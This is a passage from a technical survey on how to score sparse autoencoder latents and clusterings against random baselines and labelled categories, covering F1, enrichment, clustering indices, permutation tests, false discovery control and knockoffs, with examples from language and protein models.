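
Distances can also measure the wrong thing. Paulo and Belrose tried a related score for single latents, which uses text embeddings to check whether a text that activates the latent is closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. The scores correlated only moderately with human performance on the intruder test (0.48, against 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embeddings reflect the whole text too much and the activating token too little.

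Another check tests whether a cluster's members have related meanings. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies it to a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents and was trained on activations from a small model of children's stories. The researchers grouped latents that contributed to the same neurons at the same time, which gave 73 clusters. They then gave GPT-4o up to five descriptions from a cluster and asked it to pick the description of a held-out member from five options. The other four options described random latents from other clusters. GPT-4o chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

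Random clusters would score about 20 per cent on this test, so the result is good evidence that the clusters group latents with similar descriptions. It is weaker evidence for the clustering method, because grouping latents by decoder direction, or simply by shared words in their descriptions, might have scored as well or better. The clustering had also already used the held-out latent, which was hidden only from GPT-4o, so the test does not show that the cluster would include the same kind of latent in another crosscoder.

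### Models that have learned nothing

A latent may score well above chance without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

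| Version | Weights after the embedding | Embedding of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Step 0 | The random weights from before training | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
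| Control | Learned | New random noise at every occurrence |

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then judged the descriptions by fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained version overlapped with those for the three random versions, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored further below the trained one. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as many tokens gave similar results.

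Description scoring can therefore fail, but it failed consistently only on the control, the one version in which a word has no stable representation. In the other random versions, "papers" enters the model as the same vector every time, so a latent can learn to fire on it.

Heap and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a random network can preserve such structure. Suppose an input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

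$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same and just as sparse. An SAE may therefore recover $\mathbf{z}$ even though $W$ is untrained. In further experiments, data sometimes became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a small random network, even when the data was plain noise. Random networks might preserve sparse structure, create it, or both, and Heap and colleagues do not establish which matters more in Pythia.

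On this account, the SAEs on random models were working properly, because they found real structure in the text. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also argues that the scores are similar because random models still produce latents that fire on a single token, and these are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. Their random models had latents for "papers", "trainers" and "Stark" (as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark"). The language model described the "Stark" latent as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so anyone who read only the description would have mistaken a very simple latent for an abstract one.

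To measure how far a latent depends on single tokens, Heap and colleagues calculated its entropy over tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had good descriptions. The random versions largely lacked such latents.

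So the average description score hid a real difference between the models. Heap and colleagues accept this and do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A latent that fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2, each with 73,728 latents, with three restricted versions:

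- The Frozen Decoder keeps its decoder directions at random values, while its encoder trains normally.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps its encoder weights at random values and learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

After 5 per cent of the training steps, one ordinary SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, close to its final 86 per cent, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAEs can score well without finding new directions, which led to the Soft-Frozen version.

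The evaluation included a detection test, which needs no labels and used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per latent, and two tests that need labels, probing and editing. Probing finds the latent that best separates texts with a given label, such as a news topic, from the rest, and measures how accurately it classifies them. Editing replaces some latent values for one word with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer about the country but not its answers about other facts. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents per token.

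| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88 on detection, and the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the Frozen Decoder for probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder for editing. Trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3.

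The editing score also makes the baselines look better than they are. It averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The Frozen Decoder in the table exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

A similarity of 0.8 also leaves considerable room to learn. A Soft-Frozen direction of length 1 can take the form

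$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is its random start and $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can therefore give $\mathbf{d}$ a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of any given true direction, but this does not rule out partial alignment. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible 0.6 to about 0.31. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom explains only part of the good results.

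The free encoder is a bigger problem for the comparison because it determines when a latent fires, which is what a description is meant to capture. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's 0.88 shows that a latent can have a good description without a freely learned decoder direction. This matters to anyone who clusters decoder directions or uses them to steer a model, but it does not show that trained latents fire on meaningless patterns. Only the Frozen Encoder randomises the weights that determine when latents fire, and its detection scores were much worse, with only about 30 per cent of latents above 0.7. Even this version receives Gemma 2's learned activations, so it cannot show what would happen if the model had learned nothing.

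Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment used artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a match with a similarity above 0.8.

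In a more realistic version, some directions occurred in about one data point in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs mainly found the most common directions. Here, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly all the rare directions. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma 2, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one.

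### Choosing a suitable null

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. Their baselines and those of Heap and colleagues are both nulls, meaning comparisons in which some kind of structure should be absent, but the two nulls support different conclusions.

| A latent or SAE clearly scores better than | This is evidence that |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The activating texts share a pattern that a judge can recognise or describe |
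| An SAE on the same model with random weights | The result depends on what the model learned |
| A Frozen Encoder | The result depends on what the SAE learned about when to fire |
| A Frozen Decoder | The result depends on the learned decoder directions |

Comparing averages between trained and random models can miss a few abstract latents among many easy single-token ones. A fairer comparison would match latents from the two models on how often they fire and how many different tokens activate them. For clusters, the simplest null is a random group of latents of the same size. Labels are still needed to show that a pattern coincides with a category people already use.

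## How is a candidate scored against labelled categories?

Researchers first matched single units to labelled categories in image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared each unit with more than a thousand labelled visual concepts, such as lamps and colours. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared an SAE latent that fires on Arabic script with labels that they computed from the characters in each token. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of all tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired.

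### Precision, recall and F1

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled inputs into a selection set and a test set.
2. On the selection set, choose the activation above which the latent counts as firing.
3. Score the latent against every category on the same set, and keep the best category.
4. Score the chosen pair again on the test set with the same threshold, and report that score.

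Precision $P$ is the share of the inputs on which the latent fires that belong to the category. Recall $R$ is the share of the category on which the latent fires. F1 combines them in a way that stays close to the smaller of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a collection of 100,000 residues contains 2,000 that belong to a category, and a latent fires on 1,000 residues, 800 of which are in the category. Its precision is 800/1,000, or 0.8, its recall is 800/2,000, or 0.4, and its F1 is 0.53.

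A fixed pass mark for F1 is harder to reach for rare categories than for common ones. A latent that fires on every residue has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the category's share of the residues. Its F1 is 0.04 for a category that covers 2 per cent of residues and 0.67 for one that covers half of them. With a pass mark of 0.5, it would pass for the second category even though it does not distinguish residues in that category from the rest.

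The firing threshold also affects the score. Simon and Zou scaled each latent's activations to a maximum of 1 and tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8 for each latent-category pair. They kept the threshold with the highest F1 on 25,000 proteins, and counted a match only if F1 exceeded 0.5 on both those proteins and another 25,000.

Bau and colleagues instead counted a unit as firing on the 0.5 per cent of image locations where it was most active. This limits recall, because the unit can then cover at most a twentieth of a concept that fills 10 per cent of locations. They scored the overlap between the unit's area and the concept's area by intersection over union (Jaccard similarity) and accepted any unit that scored above 0.04, which is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cutoff as surprisingly low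 and unexplained.

The limit on recall makes low scores likely. Bau and colleagues found that different cutoffs ranked the networks in the same order, but this does little to show whether a particular unit detects lamps. Even the best available category may describe a unit poorly. When they asked people whether the chosen labels fitted the images, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the highest layer tested and 37 per cent in the lowest. Other raters accepted 91 and 82 per cent, respectively, of the labels that people had written for the same units.

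A researcher can also search in the other direction and find the best latent for each category. *Net2Vec* (2018) does this for image models, choosing the best unit on training images and reporting its score on validation images. If 200 latents match "helix", a search by latent yields 200 matches and a search by category yields one. The number of matched latents is therefore a poor measure of how many categories an SAE covers.

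Recall is harder to interpret when the labels cover long stretches of input. Simon and Zou describe a latent that fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is several hundred residues long. It fires only inside these domains, but its recall by residue is 0.011. They therefore calculate precision by residue and recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the latent fires on at least one of its residues. This raises the latent's recall to 1.

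The change is reasonable for testing whether a latent can find the domains, but it also makes high recall easier to reach by chance. A latent that fires on a random 1 per cent of residues would hit 95 per cent of domains that are 300 residues long. Its precision would still equal the category's share of all residues, so its F1 would be low for a rare category but 0.33 for one that covers 20 per cent of residues.

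### Choosing the background

Fold-enrichment compares precision with how common the category is in some background:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the category where the latent fires}}{\text{share of the category in the background}}$$

In the example above, the category makes up 2 per cent of all residues and 80 per cent of those on which the latent fires, so the enrichment is 40-fold. Suppose all 2,000 members of the category are cysteines, the collection contains 4,000 cysteines, and the latent fires only on cysteines. Half of all cysteines then belong to the category, so the enrichment among cysteines is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6-fold.

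The next table compares this latent with one that fires on every cysteine and nothing else.

| | Latent that fires on 1,000 cysteines | Latent that fires on all 4,000 cysteines |
|---|---|---|
| Category members among them | 800 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Enrichment over all residues | 40 | 25 |
| Enrichment among cysteines | 1.6 | 1.0 |

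The plain cysteine latent has the higher F1 and a 25-fold enrichment over all residues, but it does not distinguish cysteines in the category from other cysteines. Only the comparison among cysteines shows this. Tests of recurrence and coherence would not detect the problem because, as Jedryszek and Crook point out, latents for single amino acids are stable and interpretable "by construction".

The background therefore determines which claim an enrichment supports. Enrichment over all residues supports the claim that the latent fires where the category is common. Enrichment among cysteines supports the stronger claim that the latent distinguishes cysteines in the category from other cysteines. In text, the Arabic-script latent is enriched about 620-fold over all tokens, but Persian and Urdu use the same script. To claim that the latent detects the Arabic language, a researcher would have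 to use other text in that script as the background.

A good way to choose a background is to identify the simplest latent that could produce the same match and restrict the comparison to inputs on which that latent would fire. For a proposed French latent, these inputs might be texts in other languages that use accented letters. A researcher who suspects several simpler explanations can test each with its own background.

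Enrichment cannot exceed one divided by the category's share of the background, so enrichments from different backgrounds are not directly comparable. In the example, the maximum is 50-fold over all residues but only 2-fold among cysteines. An enrichment of 1.6 among cysteines is therefore substantial, and reporting the two shares (80 and 50 per cent) makes this clearer than reporting the ratio alone.

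The closest possible background for an input is the same input with only the category changed. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made such pairs for SAEs on two image models. They used an image editor to change one attribute of a photograph, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, while preserving the bird's identity, pose and surroundings. They then measured how often the latents that had been matched to an attribute switched on when the editor added it and off when the editor removed it.

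For TopK SAEs on bird photographs, the match with human labels improved as the number of latents grew from 128 to 2,048, but the response to edits of the photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. In the larger SAEs, the best-matching latents increasingly fired on something that tends to accompany the attribute. F1 scores on unedited photographs could not reveal this, because the attribute and whatever accompanies it occur together in those photographs.

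### Combining latents

An SAE may split a category among several latents, so that none has high recall. Klotz and colleagues address this by building a small set of latents for each category. They choose the latent that best matches the category, set aside the members on which it fires, and then choose the latent that best matches the rest. They count the set as firing when any of its latents fires. They stop adding latents when another would not raise F1 or when the set reaches its maximum size, which was three in their main experiments.

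In the example, the first latent covers 800 of the 2,000 members. Suppose a second latent fires on 600 other residues, of which 500 belong to the category. Together they fire on 1,600 residues and cover 1,300 members, so precision is 0.81, recall is 0.65, and F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.72.

When several latents are combined to match a label, each one mainly needs to be precise, because the others can supply the missing recall. Klotz and colleagues had the best results when they chose latents by $F_{0.5}$, which gives precision more weight than recall. Sets of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents. But the sets still performed much worse than a classifier trained on the image model's own activations, so the latents captured only part of what the model represents about these attributes.

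Searching for sets also makes coincidental matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues ran the same search on an SAE with random weights and subtracted its score as a baseline. The random SAE's score rose with the number of latents because a larger SAE offers more latents to choose from. Without the subtraction, a large SAE would look better than a small one even if training had contributed nothing.

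### Scoring a clustering

When the candidate is a clustering of inputs, the starting point is a table that counts how many inputs of each labelled class are in each cluster. Let $n_{ck}$ be the number from class $c$ in cluster $k$, and $N$ the total. Purity gives each cluster the label of its largest class, and measures the share of inputs for which that label is right:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_c n_{ck}$$

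The formula for normalised mutual information (NMI) is the same as for pairs of latents, except that an input's class and cluster replace the two latents.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of inputs. Let $T$ be the number of pairs, $A$ the number in the same class, $B$ the number in the same cluster, and $S$ the number in both the same class and the same cluster. If the clusters had nothing to do with the classes, $S$ would be about $E = AB/T$, and the index subtracts this:

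$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - E}$$

Suppose an algorithm splits each of two classes of 50 texts into two clusters of 25. Every cluster contains a single class, so purity is 1. Of the 4,950 pairs of texts, 2,450 are in the same class, and 1,200 of those are also in the same cluster. No other pairs share a cluster. $E$ is then 594, and the ARI is (1,200 − 594) / (1,825 − 594), or 0.49. The next table gives the scores for this and other clusterings of the same texts.

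| Clusters | Purity | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, identical to the classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four of 25, each from one class | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Two of 50, each with 45 from one class and 5 from the other | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| One hundred of one text each | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One containing every text | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A hundred clusters of one text each get a perfect purity score, even though they don't group any texts together. Their NMI is also above zero. NMI and ARI differ on the second and third rows because NMI can stay high when an algorithm divides classes, whereas ARI falls more steeply. Dividing a class may be a mistake, or it may reveal a real distinction missing from the labels, such as two dialects of one language. The table of counts shows which classes the algorithm divided, so it is worth reporting alongside any index.

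Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, recommends reporting two scores instead of one. Homogeneity falls when clusters mix classes, and parsimony falls when classes are spread over several clusters:

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{\log N - H(C)}$$

Here $H(C)$ is the entropy of the class labels, $H(C \mid K)$ is the part of it that remains once a text's cluster is known, and $H(K \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about a text's cluster once its class is known. The four pure clusters have a homogeneity of 1.00 and a parsimony of 0.82, and the two mixed clusters have a homogeneity of 0.53 and a parsimony of 0.92. Neither clustering is better on both scores, so NMI and ARI can rank them differently.

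A single index can also hide large differences between clusterings. Tiffeau-Mayer used k-means to group 2,000 images of handwritten digits into between 2 and 2,000 clusters. Adjusted mutual information, a version of mutual information that subtracts the level expected by chance, stayed near 0.5 from about 8 to 100 clusters. As the number of clusters increased over that range, the clusters became much purer, but each digit was spread over more of them.

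*An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure* (Dom, 2002) gives another reason not to use plain mutual information to compare clusterings with different numbers of clusters. Its measure is the number of bits per item needed to send the class labels to someone who already has the cluster labels. This includes the bits for the table that relates the two sets of labels, which grows with the number of clusters. In the example, sending the class labels takes 1 bit per text without any clusters, 0.19 bits with the four pure clusters, and 1 bit again with a hundred single-text clusters.

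Random clustering can produce a surprisingly high NMI. FeatureFinder's second language test had an NMI of 0.167, but randomly assigning its 3,400 prompts to 271 clusters of equal size would give about 0.18. The real clusters were probably uneven in size, which would change the 0.18 figure, but an NMI of 0.167 is no evidence that the clusters followed the languages.

### How many matches would chance produce?

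An SAE with 16,384 latents and a set of 433 categories give about 7.1 million pairs to test. Even if no latent were related to any category, about 7,100 of these pairs would have a p-value below 0.001 by chance, and all of them would be false matches.

As with FeatureFinder's prompts, a large data set makes even slight associations statistically significant. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied Simon and Zou's scoring to about 31 million residues. Suppose a latent fires on 1 per cent of those residues and a category covers 2 per cent. If the residues were independent, an enrichment of only 1.05-fold would have a p-value below 0.0001. F1 or enrichment can measure the size of an association, which a p-value does not.

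A high F1 is unlikely to arise by chance when the category is common. In the first example, a latent that fired on 1,000 random residues would hit about 20 members of the category and have an F1 of 0.01. Chance is more likely to produce a high F1 when the category is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts belong to a category, and each latent fires on 10 texts at random. A given latent has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting at least three members, which gives an F1 of at least 0.3. Among 16,384 latents, we would expect one or two to score this high.

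**Permuting the labels.** A researcher can measure the effect of the search by shuffling the labels among the inputs and repeating the whole search. The shuffle breaks any connection between latents and labels but preserves how often each occurs. For each shuffle, the researcher records the best score of any latent. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ of them match or beat the real best score, the p-value is

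$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

The shuffle test accounts for the number of latents, because every shuffle gives all of them the same chance to score well. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies the test to the largest difference in mean activation between two groups. The real difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached the real value, so $p$ is just below 0.005.

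In that study, dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation made random labels appear to give larger effects than the real ones, because the standard deviations under random labels were mostly noise. The researchers therefore used the raw difference.

A permutation test can also use a restricted background. To test whether a latent distinguishes one kind of cysteine from another, a researcher can shuffle the labels only among cysteines. A latent that fires equally on all cysteines would score the same after every shuffle and fail this test, though it would easily pass if the labels were shuffled across all residues.

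**Controlling the false discovery rate.** The permutation test above shows whether the best match is better than expected by chance. People who want a list of matches usually accept a few false ones and try to limit their share. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this for $m$ tests and a target rate $q$.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, as $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
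2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
3. Report the $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose 50,000 of the 7.1 million pairs have a p-value below 0.0007. Chance alone would produce about 5,000 such pairs, a tenth of the list, so the list just meets a target of $q = 0.1$. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Tests on an SAE overlap heavily because each latent appears in 433 of them and many categories share members or exclude one another. The true rate may therefore differ from the target.

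The procedure also needs very small p-values. With 200 shuffles, a permutation test cannot give a p-value below about 0.005. Reaching the 0.0007 required in this example takes at least about 1,400 shuffles, and a shorter list would need more. Calculating the p-value with a formula avoids the shuffling but adds assumptions about how the data vary.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately within each of 11 tasks to select latents associated with a model's answers. They used 7,063 prompts for selection and a separate 1,755 for evaluation. The strength of a latent's association poorly predicted the effect of removing it. When Gemma 2 completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent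 raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

They chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but the wider results are consistent with it. For single latents whose removal had some effect, a linear fit of the model's output to the latent's activation predicted the direction of the change in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in activations, were right in 91 to 97 per cent. This may be partly because the linear fit used only the last token, and so predicted no change for latents that fire elsewhere.

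Guo and colleagues also prove that a better measure of association does not solve the problem. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations in only some directions. Two models could give the same output on every such prompt and still respond differently when someone pushes the activations in a direction that those prompts don't vary. A low false discovery rate therefore concerns only the association between latents and labels.

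Confirming selected matches on held-out data greatly reduces the number of tests. If a researcher uses half of the data to choose the best latent for each of 433 categories, only those 433 pairs need testing on the other half. With a p-value cutoff of 0.001, fewer than one would be expected to pass by chance. The held-out half also gives less biased scores. The best of many scores on the selection half is usually too high, because the search favours latents that scored well by chance on those inputs.

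But new data from the same source will repeat any confusion between a category and something that accompanies it, as with the speeches from a single Congress. The plain cysteine latent, for example, would have an F1 of about 0.67 in both halves.

Resampling whole documents or proteins gives a better estimate of a score's standard error than resampling tokens or residues, because tokens in one document and residues in one protein are not independent. Suppose a latent fires on every residue of five proteins, each 200 residues long, and four of the proteins belong to the category. Its precision is 0.8. The standard error is 0.013 if all 1,000 residues are treated as independent, but 0.18 if only the five proteins are.

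To estimate the score's uncertainty, a researcher should resample whole proteins with replacement and recalculate the score each time. When splitting the data in half, the researcher should also keep all residues from a protein in the same half, because otherwise the second half partly repeats the first. Closely related proteins and copies of one news story cause the same problem, so it is safer to keep each protein family or group of near-identical documents in one half.

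**Changing the units.** Bau and colleagues tested their matches without p-values. They randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation preserved all the information in the layer and the number of units and concepts, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. If the matches had come only from trying many pairs, the rotated units would have matched just as many concepts.

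### Knockoffs

The tests above treat each latent separately, so a latent can pass only because it often fires alongside another that matches the category. The Model-X knockoff method tests whether a latent helps predict the label when the other latents are already known. Enkhbayar (2025) applied it to SAE latents in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*

The method creates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, of every latent. The copies relate to one another and to the other latents just as the originals do, so swapping any latent with its copy leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The researcher generates the copies without using the labels, so they add no information about the label beyond what the original latents contain. The method then has three steps.

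1. Fit a model that predicts the label from all the latents and all their knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a lasso-type penalty.
2. For each latent $j$, compare the size of its coefficient with that of its knockoff: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
3. Select every latent with $W_j$ at or above a threshold $\tau$.

If a latent adds nothing to the others, the model is as likely to favour the knockoff as the original, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are false. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents with $W_j$ at or above $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number with $W_j$ at or below $-t$. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$, among the nonzero sizes $|W_j|$, for which

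$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158. The formula allows this only if at most 11 latents had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or below.

The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated it by a normal distribution with the same means and roughly the same correlations. This is a poor approximation for latents that are zero on many inputs and never negative, because their knockoffs can take values that the real latents never take. The swap then changes the distribution, so the actual false discovery rate may be above or below 10 per cent. Testing the method on simulated labels that depend on a known set of latents would show how large the error is.

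Even if the assumptions hold, the 10 per cent rate is an average over repetitions of the experiment. Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false, but the method does not guarantee this for any single list. The knockoffs are also random, and the experiment used only one random seed, so another draw could select somewhat different latents.

The 512 latents were those with the highest average activation among the SAE's 32,768. This selection did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test, but it left out more than 98 per cent of the latents, including most of the rare ones, which are often the most specific. The latent with the highest $W_j$ fired on 74 per cent of inputs, so although it helps predict sentiment, it is unlikely to represent a single clear concept.

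Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25 per cent of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75 per cent do not. The 25 per cent figure is reasonable as a count of selected latents, but a latent's rejection is weak evidence that it carries no such information. If two nearly identical latents both fire on praise, neither adds much once the other is in the model, so the method may reject both. Testing each latent separately would accept both, so it might be a better choice for finding every latent related to a category.

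Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The average $W_j$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size among the rejected ones. The threshold guarantees some of this gap, and selecting the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2, but Enkhbayar presents the gap as a clear separation of signal from noise. Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative values as misleading, although under this method such values are expected from latents that merely add nothing. The reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier. Testing the 129 latents on new reviews would be a simple way to check how many still help.

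## What do matches and mismatches with labelled categories mean?

A high score shows that a latent activates on nearly the same inputs that a category covers, but doesn't show why. Low scores are much more common. Even in protein models, which have the best labels, most latents match no category.

### Results for proteins

Simon and Zou found clear matches for up to 143 of 433 Swiss-Prot categories in the smallest ESM-2, which has 8 million parameters, but fewer than 20 per cent of latents across its layers had a Swiss-Prot label. Parsan and colleagues applied the same scoring to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which supplies activations to ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The table shows how many categories had at least one TopK SAE latent with an F1 above 0.5.

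| Type of category | Categories tested | Matched in the small model | Matched in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 (28%) | 195 (76%) |
| Regions | 55 | 13 (24%) | 20 (36%) |
| Motifs | 37 | 3 (8%) | 5 (14%) |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 (13%) | 5 (33%) |
| All types | 476 | 95 (20%) | 233 (49%) |

Both SAEs had 20,480 latents, so the large model did not benefit from having more latents to search. A category may therefore lack a match because the protein model never learned to represent it well, even if the SAE works properly. The gap between domains and motifs is harder to interpret because the scoring measures recall by domain, which makes long domains easier to match than short motifs. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that another random seed might change their results.

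Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, compared latents with a much larger set of labels: 562 residue-level categories and 8,714 protein-level ones, such as protein families. RumiFold is a general-purpose language model that they trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about proteins. It reads each protein through ESM-C, a separate protein language model, and stores values for every residue to use when it answers. Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on these stored values and on ESM-C's output. They labelled a latent with a category only if it predicted that category on held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did.

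They also counted how many categories of functional interest had their own latent before and after training RumiFold to predict terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do.

| SAE trained on | Latents with a label | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C's output | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
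| RumiFold after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

In an untrained SAE, 1.1 per cent of latents had a label. If latents pass by accident at this rate, about one in twelve of RumiFold's labelled latents passed by accident, and the rest reflect something the SAE learned.

The SAE on ESM-C has the most labelled latents but covers the fewest functional sites, because most of its labelled latents detect protein families. Most labelled latents in RumiFold's SAE also detect a family or domain, and fire on a few residues of each member. About one in a hundred responds to a particular kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75). A researcher looking for active sites would do better with RumiFold's SAE, even though a smaller share of its latents have labels.

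### Results for texts and companies

A collection of texts can have several correct groupings. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Clusters made using only the latents relevant to one property matched that property's labels more precisely than clusters of ordinary text embeddings, which followed topic. A good clustering by sentiment would still score badly against the topic labels.

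The researchers then clustered 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems, using latents related to step-by-step reasoning. One cluster contained solutions that used words such as "first" and "then", and another contained ones that connected steps with "so" or "since". The data had no labels for reasoning style. In the sorting test described earlier, a language model put 55 to 75 per cent of the solutions back in their original cluster. For clusters of ordinary embeddings, which grouped problems about money or time, the figure ranged from 42 to 98 per cent.

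In ordinary embedding space, the SAE clusters were only slightly more compact than random groups of solutions. The researchers had expected this result if the SAE had found groupings that embeddings miss. But arbitrary clusters would also look almost random in that space, so most of the evidence that these clusters are meaningful comes from the sorting test.

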